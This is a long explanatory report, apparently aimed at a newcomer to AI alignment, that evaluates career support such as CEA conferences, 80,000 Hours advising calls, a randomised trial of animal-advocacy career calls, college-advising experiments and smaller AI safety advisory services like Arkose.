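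Random assignment, which evaluators have used to study career calls, would mostly solve the problem of comparing unlike groups. Fodor and Tidmarsh proposed admitting a random half of about sixty borderline applicants. With only thirty people per group, the trial would have even less statistical power than the original study unless organisers repeated it at many conferences. Borderline applicants may also benefit less than others. Excluding strong applicants at random would avoid that problem, but could deprive a conference of some speakers and volunteers and hurt the people it turned away. An easier option is to compare attendees with people who were accepted but had to cancel. There were too few of them in Australia, but CEA could pool them across all its conferences for several years.

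### CEA's response and its count of alumni in high-impact jobs

CEA's events team welcomed the study and admitted it had not done a great job of publishing its own evaluations. It called the null result useful, because it had often claimed that its events change attitudes and behaviour. But it did not expect to change its view of how the events help people. It considered the study too small to settle much, and it mainly hoped that attendees would find new roles, opportunities and collaborators, with a few cases providing much of the value. It acknowledged that it also wants people to donate more and make more connections, and that the study found no lasting effect on either.

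CEA has since started to count, for each year, the people who hold a job it considers high-impact and who took part in at least one CEA programme during the previous three calendar years. It uses public LinkedIn data to identify the jobs. Li and colleagues put the total at about 2,250 for 2024 and 2,700 for 2025. CEA's access to the data ended in November 2025, so the 20% growth is partly an extrapolation.

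This count is closer to what CEA wants to achieve than the number of events people attend. However, it covers all of CEA's programmes, and clicking a link in its newsletter counts as taking part. About 30% of the increase came from professionals who already had high-impact jobs when they first engaged with CEA. Li and colleagues say they do not credit CEA with all the career changes behind the rest, since many other organisations also help people change careers. The count also leaves out donations and valuable work that is hard to recognise from a job title.

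Better evidence may follow. In a comment on the post by Li and colleagues in February 2026, a new CEA staff member said they had been hired to build up its monitoring and evaluation, and that measuring CEA's effect on careers and donations was a top priority.

### Effects on research

None of these studies measured whether anyone's research improved. An evaluator could collect drafts from newcomers before and after a conference and have specialists grade them without knowing who had attended. But because the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study often disagreed, this evaluation would need many drafts and several graders for each.

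Looking for specific changes would be easier. If a researcher at a conference told Ruth to test an untrained model, an evaluator could check the history of her code to see whether she first did so before or after the meeting. The evaluator would still have to estimate what she would have done without the meeting.

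## Career calls at 80,000 Hours

Ruth doesn't have to wait for the next conference to talk through her job offer. 80,000 Hours, a London-based nonprofit named after the rough number of working hours in a career, offers free advising calls. Donors fund them in the hope that advisees will do more good than they otherwise would. By November 2026 the organisation had spoken with over 8,000 people, according to its *Talk through what's happening in AI, and what you can do*.

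### From the application to the call

The application takes about ten minutes. Applicants describe their situation and what they would like to discuss, and a couple of paragraphs on their current thinking are enough. They should hear back within two to three weeks. If Ruth's employer wants an answer sooner, she should mention the deadline on the form and email the team.

An automated system helps with the first review. 80,000 Hours developed the system's criteria from more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. When the organisation is highly confident that staff would make the same decision as the system, it may apply that decision without anyone reading the application. In many cases, staff then look at the application. They also check periodically that the system's decisions still match their own. Applicants can email to request another review.

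Agreement with staff is a limited standard because staff make mistakes. In Hoskin's *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, a question-and-answer session from 2023, advisers acknowledged that the service had turned away people who went on to successful careers. A system that copies staff decisions would presumably reject similar people.

Successful applicants choose an adviser, book a time and fill out a preparation document about what they value, which problems they want to work on and which careers appeal to them. Abigail Hoskin, then an adviser, wrote on the Centre for Effective Altruism's online forum that advisees consistently name this document as one of the most valuable parts of the service. Anyone can copy it and spend an hour on it without applying.

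### Who gets a call

80,000 Hours looks for people who make social impact one of their main career goals, think about it analytically and could excel in a demanding job. They should know its basic ideas, for instance from its career guide or an introductory EA course, and be interested in the problems it considers most pressing, especially risks from AI.

The service now focuses on people "in a position to make a big difference soon", which often means at least five years of work experience. In an earlier post, Hoskin wrote that it could best help people in early or mid-career, often between 20 and 40. Students can still apply, but those hoping to enter alignment research are probably less likely to get a call than before. Ruth's software experience should improve her chances, and she can come with a single question.

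Demand has grown much faster than the number of calls. The table shows figures from 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025, which also includes advisees' ratings of how useful the calls were, from 1 to 7. The fourth column shows calls divided by applications.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls as a share of applications | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31% | 5.91 |
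| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38% | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25% | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19% | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14% | 6.03 |

The ratio is only a rough guide to the acceptance rate. Someone who applies in December may not have a call until January, and some accepted applicants may never book one. People can also apply more than once, and some calls are second conversations with former advisees. But these complications are unlikely to explain such a large fall. Applicants with years of relevant experience and a strong interest in AI probably have a better chance than 14%, and other applicants probably have a worse one.

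Part of the fall was deliberate. 80,000 Hours raised its bar for applicants, partly because it had too few advisers, and this cut the number of calls by about 20%. It also began seeking out talented people who could soon contribute to AI safety and offering them calls, which takes up some of its limited time.

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 set a target of roughly 300 calls for its four advisers in the first quarter of 2026, or about six a week each. In May 2026, its *Open position* advertised for up to three more advisers, who would each hold 10 to 12 conversations a week. Five advisers now take calls. If all five worked at that pace, they would hold more than twice as many calls as the first-quarter target, but newcomers would benefit only if the bar for getting a call did not rise further.

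### What rejection does to applicants

In 2024 there were about 8,000 more applications than calls. A former manager of the advisers wrote in the 2023 session that the harm people most often reported was being rejected and left demotivated. Few people reported harm, but the most discouraged may have been the least likely to answer a survey. One rejected applicant, a teacher in higher education, asked in a comment on Hoskin's post whether the team had seen them as "a lost cause" or as someone who needed no help.

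A rejection doesn't settle that question. 80,000 Hours tells applicants that the decision can depend on whether an adviser knows of a suitable role or contact, and that it isn't a judgment of how much good they will do. Hoskin, whom the service had also once rejected, argued that filling in the application is useful in itself and encouraged people to reapply after six months. Staff often suggest someone else to talk to, and anyone can use the organisation's AI advisor without applying.

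One critic suggested that a small team of advisers could instead manage a larger group of vetted volunteers. The head of advising at the time replied that the team had spent much of a year looking for a model that would reject fewer people but found none that seemed as effective.

### What the advisers know about alignment

Of the five current advisers, Sudhanshu Kasewa seems to have the most relevant technical experience. He has been a research engineer at a start-up and a PhD student in robotics. According to Hoskin's post, he also did machine learning research in academia and contributed to a newsletter that summarises alignment papers. Emily Dardaman researched risks from advanced AI at a consulting firm's think tank. The others have worked in finance, law and politics, and global health. None of their profiles mentions a job as an alignment researcher.

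The advisors keep up with the field. According to the 2026 job advert, a specialist in AI safety, AI policy or biosecurity should take them seriously, and within a year they should be able to disagree credibly with senior people in two or three narrower areas. That is a high standard for career advice, but an advisor can know which research groups are hiring, and have a view on their strategies, without being able to tell whether Ruth picked the right baseline for her attention heads. If she wants to try a technical question anyway, Kasewa would be the obvious person to ask.

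A commenter on Hoskin's post complained that the advisers had too little professional experience. Hoskin agreed that more experience would be valuable and asked for recommendations. The team has since recruited Jack Rafferty, who founded and ran a charity that fights lead poisoning. The advert particularly encouraged people with a track record in research, policy or entrepreneurship to apply.

### What happens in the call

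The adviser usually starts a call with someone early in their career by asking what they do now and what they would do by default. They then discuss which problems most need attention, regardless of the person's skills, and which of these the person could help solve. They compare long-term paths and any immediate decisions, and write a plan for the next week, month, six months and year. If someone has already settled on a problem, the conversation may turn to how they expect their work to help.

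Ruth's choice between a job and a research programme suits this format well, but Hoskin's outline doesn't include comments on an advisee's research. The advisers don't usually edit CVs or rehearse interviews either. Hoskin thought they helped most by giving broader advice, such as how to approach a big decision, and by spotting misconceptions that hold people back.

The 2023 session shows what the advisers might say to someone like Ruth. Hoskin suggested that people interested in technical safety read existing papers, try replicating some, and apply to organisations or training programmes if they enjoy it. Ruth has already done the first two. The advisers warned against reading much into one or two rejections. But if about ten applications in a row led to no interviews, Hoskin recommended building skills in industry, and a colleague added that a period as a software engineer would improve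 someone's chances in AI safety and give them a solid fallback. The advisers disagreed about taking time off to do independent research, which Hoskin feared could leave people isolated and anxious.

Based on that advice, Ruth could reasonably take the job and keep applying. But the answers are three years old, so she should ask about the current market. Hoskin admitted having overestimated people's chances of getting technical safety jobs until another adviser pointed out the mistake.

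At that time colleagues could catch such errors because the team recorded most calls, with permission, and shared many for feedback. The former manager had commented on more than 100 calls. He or she had also twice spent over five hours investigating concerns about an adviser, and each time concluded that there was no continuing risk of harm. Such checks can catch an insensitive remark or a false claim, but it may take years to learn that reasonable-sounding advice was wrong.

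In 2023, an adviser spent about two and a quarter hours on each person, including the call, preparation, notes, introductions and emails.

### Introductions and later contact

80,000 Hours made over 1,500 introductions in 2025 to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators, probably more than one per call. *How to have high impact conversations* (Hutchinson, 2024) explains that advisers also introduce people to specialists, who can describe what they do all day, how they got their jobs and what outsiders tend not to know. Meeting someone who made a similar career move can make that move seem more achievable. The team, which Hutchinson led at the time, found these specialists through conferences, referrals, direct approaches and its own former applicants.

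One former advisee, Bradley Wilson, said that even seemingly generic accounts of a specialist's career had been surprisingly helpful, because people let slip details about who gets into a field and how.

An introduction could be more valuable to Ruth than the call, because it might put her in touch with someone who can judge her experiment. She would have to ask for this explicitly. An adviser who hears only about her job offer will probably look for a hiring manager or someone who has made a similar career change, and neither would necessarily know much about attention heads. Hutchinson's guidance also suggests that specialists may want questions in advance, so Ruth could send her result and the one question she most needs answered.

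After the call, advisees can join an online group of former advisees and let the team recommend them for jobs. They can also write to their adviser when a big decision comes up, though 80,000 Hours often speaks to people only once. It is most willing to arrange another call when something has changed, such as when someone has explored several options and must choose between the last few. The organisation has also made small grants to help people change careers, and its 2026 advert invited applicants who could develop a clearer strategy for these grants.

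### What the ratings and plan changes show

Advisees who answered liked their calls, giving them an average usefulness rating of 6.03 in 2024. In 2023, Hoskin reported that 97% of respondents had given at least 4 out of 7, which meant "somewhat useful", and 75% had given 6 or 7. The annual average has barely changed since 2020, despite large changes in who is accepted for a call. The ratings don't measure whether the advice was right, which advisees may not find out for years.

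80,000 Hours also reports that 95% of the people it has advised would recommend the service to a friend, and that 76% said they had changed their plans to something higher-impact. These figures appeared in September 2026 in 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* and were the same in November. The organisation does not say alongside them how many people answered or how long after their calls. The 76% is closer to measuring the service's goal than the 95%, which is another measure of satisfaction.

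A changed plan may not lead to anything. Advisees also judge for themselves whether the new plan is better, perhaps by the standards they have just discussed with their adviser. If Ruth came to agree that AI was the most pressing problem and decided to apply to MATS, she could truthfully report a higher-impact plan before MATS accepted her. Because people tend to seek advice when they are already thinking about a change, many of the 76% might have changed their plans without a call. Some of the changes may also be due to the preparation document rather than the call.

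### What alignment researchers credit

Several researchers have publicly credited the calls with helping their careers. Zac Kenton, now at Google DeepMind, wrote that introductions from 80,000 Hours were a big part of getting an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and that the organisation also helped Kenton win a grant for AI safety research. Rosie Campbell found a job as assistant director of a research centre at Berkeley "as a direct result of advising".

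Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic, praised the advisers' connections in AI safety and found their advice more insightful than most of what peers and mentors had offered. This testimonial comes closest to comparing the calls with help from other researchers, but it is about advice in general. None of the people quoted mentions getting comments on an experiment or a draft.

A more recent testimonial, in 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, gives more detail. An adviser introduced someone to the chief of staff of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, who encouraged them to apply for a newly advertised role they had missed on job boards. They got the job within a few weeks. They might have found the advert later on their own, but the introduction clearly had an effect that a satisfied advisee could not have imagined in hindsight.

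80,000 Hours chose all of these stories, but they suggest that Ruth should ask for a contact, a source of funding or an unadvertised job. An adviser can provide these more easily than an opinion on her method.

### Would they have succeeded anyway?

In the early 2020s, a critic argued that the service picks people who already have plenty of advantages, citing testimonials from a machine learning PhD student at Cambridge and the president of a student group at Harvard Law School. The head of advising replied that testimonials give people's positions a year or two after the call, and that at least one of the two probably didn't hold theirs yet at the time of the call. Advisers also looked for people they could offer something useful, including introductions, which should favour people who needed help.

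The reply deals with the job titles but leaves most of the problem unresolved. 80,000 Hours still selects people for their ability to excel, and now also for their ability to contribute soon, so many advisees, like many MATS alumni, might have done well anyway.

80,000 Hours has tried to estimate its counterfactual effect by surveying advisees again some time after the call, tracking what they go on to do and comparing its programmes with one another. In 2021 it paused its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates, partly because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. It resumed headhunting in 2023. Staff have published some results of their older evaluations of advising, but not the later data behind their decision to expand it in the early 2020s.

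80,000 Hours applies a stricter test to its headhunting. In the first half of 2025, it counted 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not been considering and who had not applied by another route. Staff admit that firm conclusions are difficult even with this test, but they could apply a similar one to introductions made during advising, by asking the employer whether it already knew of the person and the advisee whether they had already planned to apply. The SaferAI case would probably pass, but a general report that a call had been inspiring would not.

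Staff acknowledged in 2023 that effects on careers are hard to discover and often take years to appear. The 2026 advert listed analyses of "whether advising is working" among the projects a new adviser might take on. Another organisation has tested similar calls in a randomised trial.

### A service with a view on which problems matter

Since 2016, 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem. In early 2025 it decided to put its new efforts into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, that few people were working on the risks and that there was still time to influence laws and norms.

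The decision changed advising less than it changed the podcast or website, because advisers already prioritized people interested in AI. Applicants mainly interested in other areas now face a higher bar, though the service still accepts some.

One reader feared the movement was losing a careers service for people interested in many problems, and would have preferred a separate AI organisation with a different name. Staff replied that they had considered a separate website, but wanted 80,000 Hours itself to reflect how urgent they thought the problem of AI was. They kept the older material online and said not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

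In 2023 someone asked the advisers for figures to refute the rumour that they tell everyone to go into AI safety, but they had none. They said they were more likely to point people towards the field than away from it, though they left the decision to the advisee and would discuss alternatives with anyone who had burned out or made little progress with applications.

This focus mostly helps Ruth, who has already chosen alignment, because advisers spend much of their time on that field. It could mislead her if an adviser underestimated what she would gain from a few years in an ordinary software job. She can guard against that by asking the adviser what would have to be true for the software job to be the better choice.

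### Should advisers send people to frontier AI companies?

80,000 Hours lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI systems, among the employers of its former advisees. Critics think people worried about AI should not work at such companies.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024) answers that "it's complicated". Drawing on three surveys of experts, it supports some roles that directly reduce catastrophic risks, including alignment and interpretability research, some governance work, and security work to prevent model theft. People in these roles may have better models, more computing power and stronger collaborators than they would elsewhere. Most other jobs, from training larger models to sales and communications, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding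 these unless someone has great confidence in the company's leadership.

Safety research can also speed up AI development. The article's example is training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made the models easier to control but also more useful, and therefore more attractive to build. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does.

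The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* takes a harder line, arguing that no company has a workable approach to aligning AI smarter than people, that one more researcher is unlikely to change this, and that a contract might prevent that researcher from sharing an important discovery. Koehler (2024) wrote, when introducing the revised *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, that events since the first version had made the 80,000 Hours team more concerned, although it still thought some people should take these jobs.

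In October 2026, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wrote an open letter to researchers at frontier AI companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that colleagues and high pay can gradually change what employees believe, and advises them to keep friends outside the company and be financially ready to quit.

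But it does not ask all of them to leave. Its 2026 page for people at these companies says they have rare influence that "may disappear soon", and gives examples of how others have used theirs. Some OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. Other people it cites had left, including Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. The remaining disagreement with Bengio is largely about whether people can do enough good inside the companies to justify staying, which surveys of expert opinion cannot settle.

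80,000 Hours discloses a possible conflict of interest in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone with an offer from either company has good reason to consult a critic as well as an adviser, though this connection doesn't make the advice wrong.

Ruth's current offer comes from outside the field, so she can postpone this decision. 80,000 Hours supports taking interpretability posts at frontier companies, but she would need to check that the role hadn't changed during hiring, because the organisation has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try for other jobs partway through.

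## A randomised trial of one-hour career calls

80,000 Hours cannot tell how many of its advisees would have changed their plans without a call. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work improving the lives of animals, tried to find this out for its own calls by turning away half of the applicants at random. The calls lasted about an hour and were similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours, so the results are relevant to alignment careers despite the different field.

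### How the trial worked

The charity publicly registered its plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. It randomly invited 68 of the 134 applicants to book a call, and 62 had one. The other 66, the control group, got an email apologising that the charity could not offer them the service. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar on average, even in unrecorded traits such as ambition.

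Six months after people applied, a survey measured four things. Attitude questions covered which causes people thought most important and how they felt about effective altruism. Career-plan questions covered changes to their intended studies, internships, jobs and long-term paths. A score for career-related behaviours counted steps such as finding a role, applying for one or joining a directory of animal advocates. The fourth measure was a single question about how recent changes of plan had affected the good people expected to do.

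The analysis included everyone invited who gave usable answers, whether or not they had a call. Excluding the six who never had a call could have biased the comparison, because they may have been less motivated than the rest.

### What people reported after six months

People invited to a call scored 1.05 points higher on career-related behaviours than the control group. According to the charity's write-up on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum, this meant that about one in ten more people had found a role that they thought could help them do more for animals. There were similar increases in each of the shares who had substantially changed how much they donated or volunteered, had several in-depth conversations about their plans, and joined the directory. Two in ten more had changed which nonprofits they supported.

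These steps are not equally valuable. Joining a directory takes a few minutes, while a new job can change years of someone's work.

Invited people also scored 0.48 points higher on how much good they expected to do. This is equivalent to a quarter of them moving up one step on the scale, for example from "no change or very similar impact" to "somewhat higher impact". The difference in career plans was not statistically significant, and the charity found no effect on attitudes. Its staff had predicted better results, but later thought they had not considered carefully enough what the scores would mean.

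With so few people, the margin of error is wide. For example, if 30% of the control group and 40% of the invited group had found a new role, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about minus 6 to plus 26 percentage points, even with survey answers from all 134 people. The charity warned that few of the differences on individual questions were significant.

The control group had also just been rejected, which 80,000 Hours' advisers say can demotivate people. If the rejection discouraged some of them from looking for work, the trial would overstate the benefit of a call for someone deciding whether to apply. But some may have found advice elsewhere, which would make the trial understate the benefit.

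### How missing answers can create an effect

A more serious problem is differential attrition, in which more people, or different kinds of people, drop out of one group than the other. Suppose 100 people apply for calls that have no effect. The charity invites 50 and turns away 50, and 20 in each group make progress in their careers.

Of the invited people, 40 answer the survey, and 16 of those made progress, so the group's success rate appears to be 40%, which is correct. Only 30 of the 50 rejected people answer. The 20 who found jobs are busy and have no obligation to the charity, so just 9 of them reply, compared with 21 of the other 30. The control group's success rate therefore appears to be 30% instead of 40%, and a useless call seems to have helped one person in ten.

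The bias can also go the other way. If rejected people who made no progress were too discouraged to answer, 18 of the 30 replies might come from people who had succeeded. The control group's rate would then appear to be 60%, and the call would seem harmful.

Many people in both groups of the trial failed to complete both surveys, and more dropped out of the control group. David Reinstein, an economist who had given feedback on drafts of the write-up, recalled in a comment that the remaining members of the two groups also differed in traits recorded before the invitations went out. Random assignment should have balanced those traits, so he took this as a sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of each group. He could not be confident that the calls had any effect, and thought the charity should have stated its results even more tentatively. The charity replied that it agreed with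 much of this, including that attrition was a substantial problem.

Reinstein mentioned a way to calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. In the example above, 80% of invited people answered but 60% of the control group did. To equalise the response rates, an analyst would discard 10 of the 40 invited respondents. If all ten had succeeded, 6 successes would remain among 30 people, or 20%, and if none had, 16 would remain, or 53%. The control group's success rate was 30%, so the effect could be anything from minus 10 to plus 23 percentage points. Reinstein warned that such ranges are usually very wide when many people drop out.

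### The reanalysis

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the EA movement, reanalysed the data with different methods. It found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The charity ran further regressions, which somewhat reassured it that the calls caused the differences. But regressions can usually correct only for recorded differences, and nobody knows how the missing participants' careers turned out.

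The trial is therefore weak evidence that the calls helped, and it is too small to show that they did not.

### Looking people up on LinkedIn

The charity also measured career changes without a survey. In late July and early August 2021, 7.5 to 13 months after people had applied, it checked their LinkedIn profiles and compared their current roles with the ones they held when they applied. This largely avoids the problem of missing answers and prevents people from exaggerating their progress to please an adviser they liked.

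The charity called the results promising for both the calls and an online course it was testing. But it acknowledged that judging roles in this way is subjective, and that many people would need longer to act on a new plan.

Reinstein considered this the most useful data to pursue. He suggested that an outside rater judge the roles without knowing which group people were in, or that an AI model classify them. He also suggested limiting future studies to people with LinkedIn accounts, or paying participants enough that nearly all of them would answer a follow-up survey. The participants applied about six years ago, so the charity could now look them up again to see whether any early difference lasted.

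### Calls compared with an online course

The course took about nine weeks and covered animal advocacy, effective altruism and career strategy. The charity tested it in a separate trial with the same design. The clearest difference was in career plans, where people invited to the course scored 0.67 points higher than the control group. About two in ten more people reported a small change to their long-term plans. The charity guessed that a call did slightly more for each participant than the course, but calls took far more staff time.

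| | Calls | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| People invited | 68 | 161 |
| People who took part | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least 10% |
| Staff time | about 15 weeks | about 10 weeks |
| Staff time per applicant, assuming a 40-hour week | 4.5 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Time asked of each participant | about 1 hour | about 10 hours |

The calls took 15 weeks of staff time for 134 applicants and the course took 10 weeks for 321, so the calls took roughly 3.6 times as much staff time per applicant. The ratio is almost the same per person invited.

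These figures include the time spent setting up each service. The charity estimated that one more call would take about two hours, including preparation and follow-up. At that rate, 62 calls would take about three of the 15 weeks, so an established service could spend much less time per call than the trial did. However, adding one more person to the course would take almost no extra time.

Based on this, the charity guessed that the course was slightly more cost-effective. In a rough model of larger versions of both services, the course did about twice as well, but small changes to the inputs produced very different results.

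The comparison is also weak because different people applied for each service. Harris (2020) announced both in *Careers advising calls and an online course about impact-focused animal advocacy*. The course was for people new to animal advocacy or career planning, and the calls were for people already interested in an animal advocacy career who wanted to discuss their options. Applicants for calls tended to know more about effective altruism, and 56% of them were women, compared with 73% of course applicants.

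Someone about to apply for jobs may need only some encouragement, while a newcomer may change their plans long before acting on them. The charity randomly assigned people within each trial, but not between the two services, so it can't tell how much of the difference is due to the applicants. To find out, it would have to randomly assign people from a single pool to a call, the course or neither. Reinstein thought the write-up put too much emphasis on this comparison given how little evidence there was.

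The charity nevertheless acted on it. According to Animal Advocacy Careers' *Program 1 achievements* (2022), calls open to any applicant were about half as cost-effective as the course for the same staff time. The charity therefore began offering calls to promising applicants for its other programmes and tried group coaching, which reached 54 people in two sessions. Charity Entrepreneurship, which had helped to found Animal Advocacy Careers, evaluated it in late 2023 and reported that the charity now reserved career advice calls for very promising people and relied more on groups. It still gave individual advice, and its *AAC is hiring a career advisor* advertised a 25-hour-a-week post supporting applicants one-on-one.

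### Larger experiments with college applicants

Researchers in the United States have tested remote advice on far more people. In *College Advising at a National Scale*, Sullivan, Castleman and colleagues (2021) studied CollegePoint, a free service for teenagers from low- and middle-income families who score in the top tenth on college entrance exams. Advisers use phone, text and video to help them apply to college. The goal is for more of these students to attend colleges where over 70% of students graduate.

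After students signed up, the researchers assigned 19,026 of them to an adviser and 6,670 to a control group. In the control group, 50.1% went to one of the target colleges. Having an adviser raised this by 1.3 percentage points. The effect was 3.2 points for students who finished school during the COVID-19 pandemic and 1.4 points for the previous year's students, but the difference was not significant. Advised students were no more likely than the control group to stay in college.

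In *Virtual Advising for High-Achieving High School Students* (2020), Gurantz, Pender and colleagues studied a similar service, but they picked students from exam records instead of waiting for them to sign up. They offered advice to 12,215 of the 16,256 students they picked. The offer raised attendance at the target colleges by 2.7 percentage points and had no effect on whether students went to college at all. Of those offered an adviser, 44% used one. If the offer did nothing for the rest, the effect on those who took part was 2.7 divided by 0.44, or about 6.1 points.

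Both studies took their main results from national enrolment records, so survey non-response hardly affected them. Relying on surveys could have misled the researchers, because when Sullivan and colleagues also asked students about their experience, the roughly 70% who replied had been in touch with their advisers nearly twice as often as those who didn't reply.

The trial's size was another advantage. If half of the control group succeeds, a trial with 67 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 24 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 2.7 points with the same probability would take more than 5,000 people per group. These calculations assume nobody drops out.

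Months of college advice had only small effects, so it would be surprising if an hour's call moved one person in ten into a new role. Adults who seek out a call may be more ready to act than teenagers who respond to an email, and finding a job differs from choosing a college. Even so, the college results make it more likely that missing answers or chance inflated the effects in the animal advocacy trial.

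### How much applies to alignment careers

Ruth is like the people who applied for the animal advocacy calls. She already knows which problem she wants to work on, has taken some steps and needs help choosing the next one. The trial gives her some reason to hope that a call would prompt her to apply for something or talk to more people.

The college studies suggest that Ruth should have the call early. CollegePoint students were in touch with their advisers more in the autumn, when they were applying, than in the spring, when they were choosing between offers. Having an adviser raised the share who applied to at least one of the most selective colleges by 3 percentage points. But only 22% of surveyed students said their adviser had influenced their final choice, while 66% said their parents had. Ruth may likewise benefit more from learning about a fellowship before its deadline than from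 discussing an offer she already has.

The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. The animal advocacy trial accepted anyone who applied, whereas 80,000 Hours is selective, and the people it chooses may use advice better or need it less. Alignment programmes also have few places. If a call helps Ruth get one, another applicant misses out, so the benefit to the field depends on how much better she is than that applicant. A trial that only compares people who got a call with people who didn't would not measure that benefit.

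Animal Advocacy Careers now interviews people who found jobs through its services and discounts each case based on the job's importance and what would probably have happened anyway. Eight people who found jobs through its job board counted as 2.7 full successes under this method. Charity Entrepreneurship recommended adding confidence intervals and clearer rules for judging what would have happened otherwise. The interviews cannot replace a control group, but an alignment career service could start using them immediately.

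A newer trial, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya*, compares advice from people, from AI and from both combined among about 4,000 jobseekers. It also varies whether the AI only recommends an occupation or also encourages the person and helps them act. This should help show whether guidance works by informing people or by getting them to act. The animal advocacy results fit the second explanation slightly better, because behaviour appeared to change but attitudes did not.

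80,000 Hours has enough applicants to run its own trial. If 30% of people would apply to an alignment programme without a call and 40% would with one, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. 80,000 Hours could offer calls to a random half of 700 borderline applicants, then check everyone's public profiles two years later. Those 350 or so calls would be roughly a quarter of the number it held in 2024.

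Neither the animal advocacy trial nor the college studies tested feedback on research. An evaluator could test this by giving a random half of a group of newcomers a call with a specialist, then grading everyone's drafts.

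## Advisers who specialise in entry to AI safety

Most people who apply for a call with 80,000 Hours don't get one. Smaller services also give free advice, some of them only to people who want to work on AI safety, but many newcomers have never heard of them. *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* (Robertson, 2025) announced a page on the resource site AISafety.com that would list them all. Robertson had found a job largely through an 80,000 Hours call.

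### What the AISafety.com list contains

The latest version of the *Advisors* page, dated 16 March 2026, lists 21 active entries. Sixteen are labelled "Career/contribution", four are labelled "Other", and one, a monthly group call for volunteers, has no label. A shorter version with the same date lists 19 active entries, 15 of them for career or contribution advice. It omits the volunteers' call and Gergő Gáspár, who directs the European Network for AI Safety and gives career advice. Both versions also list three inactive services.

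The labels don't reliably show who gives research feedback. Of the four "Other" entries, only Gurkenglas, an individual, offers advice on alignment research, along with maths and coding. Pip Foweraker helps with grants, tax and budgets, Katalina Hernandez with legal and policy questions, and Sync Coaching with interpersonal skills. Effective Thesis has the career label, but its advisers also comment on students' research.

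The number of entries is also a poor measure of how many people can get a call, since Gurkenglas and 80,000 Hours each count as one entry. *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping* (Hautala and JDBauman, 2025) has better figures, which are estimates that career advisers compiled at the London conference that June. It describes 17 organisations, of which only Successif works solely on AI safety. By these estimates, the generalist service Probably Good advises about 500 people a year, roughly a third as many as 80,000 Hours.

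The four services in the table differ widely. The yearly figures for Successif and Effective Thesis come from Hautala and JDBauman, who did not cover the other two. Arkose's figure is its total number of calls averaged over the 19 months in which it held them.

| Service | Who qualifies | Conversations | People a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkose (now closed) | Professors, doctoral students, and industry researchers and engineers with machine-learning experience | Nearly always one, 37 minutes on average | About 200 |
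| Successif | Professionals with at least five years' experience, typically over ten | Several, over weeks or months | 300–400 |
| AI Safety Quest | Anyone who wants to study or work on AI safety | A call of 30 to 60 minutes | Unknown |
| Effective Thesis | Students working on a thesis, and recent graduates who want career advice | Usually one, sometimes monthly | 50–100 |

A newcomer should check a service's own page before relying on it, because the list is almost nine months old. Its entries change when somebody notices that a service has opened or closed. For example, when Probably Good announced in a forum post that its advising was back, a reader replied that they had just updated its status on the list.

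### Arkose and the professors who had not asked for advice

Unlike most career services, which wait for applications, Arkose contacted people directly to reach researchers who could soon lead alignment projects but knew little about the field. Its staff emailed 200 to 500 machine-learning professionals a week, and about 2.3% responded. According to its closing announcement, Arkose spoke with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It found 179 of them by writing to people who had published papers at the main machine-learning conferences.

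Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* describes calls in which an adviser introduced catastrophic risks from AI, explained which research directions suited the person's expertise, and suggested jobs, grants or courses. The adviser also commented on any plan the person already had for getting involved. Arkose promised help as needed for six months afterwards, and 114 people set goals for staff to check on.

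Of the people who gave feedback right after their first call with Arkose, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so the share would be about 41% if the call did nothing for the others. Most of the reported gains were small. Arkose's 2024 update on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum gives figures for the first 86 respondents. About 62% expected to get involved up to three months sooner than they otherwise would have, 14% expected to get involved three to twelve months sooner, and three people reported a significant change of direction.

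These were predictions, made while the conversation was fresh. Arkose sent another form after six months and reported 12 replies in a later funding bid. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Those are impressive results for a half-hour conversation, but the 12 who replied were probably among the keenest of the 223 people Arkose had spoken with by then.

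Arkose closed because it ran out of money. It cost about $25,000 a month to run, or roughly $1,000 per call at its planned number of calls. In its last appeal, Arkose asked for $200,000 to keep going for another year and wrote that several funders had found it close to their bar for funding. The funders explained little else, and Arkose guessed that some may have worried that a clumsy approach would put off senior researchers. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about whether the calls worked.

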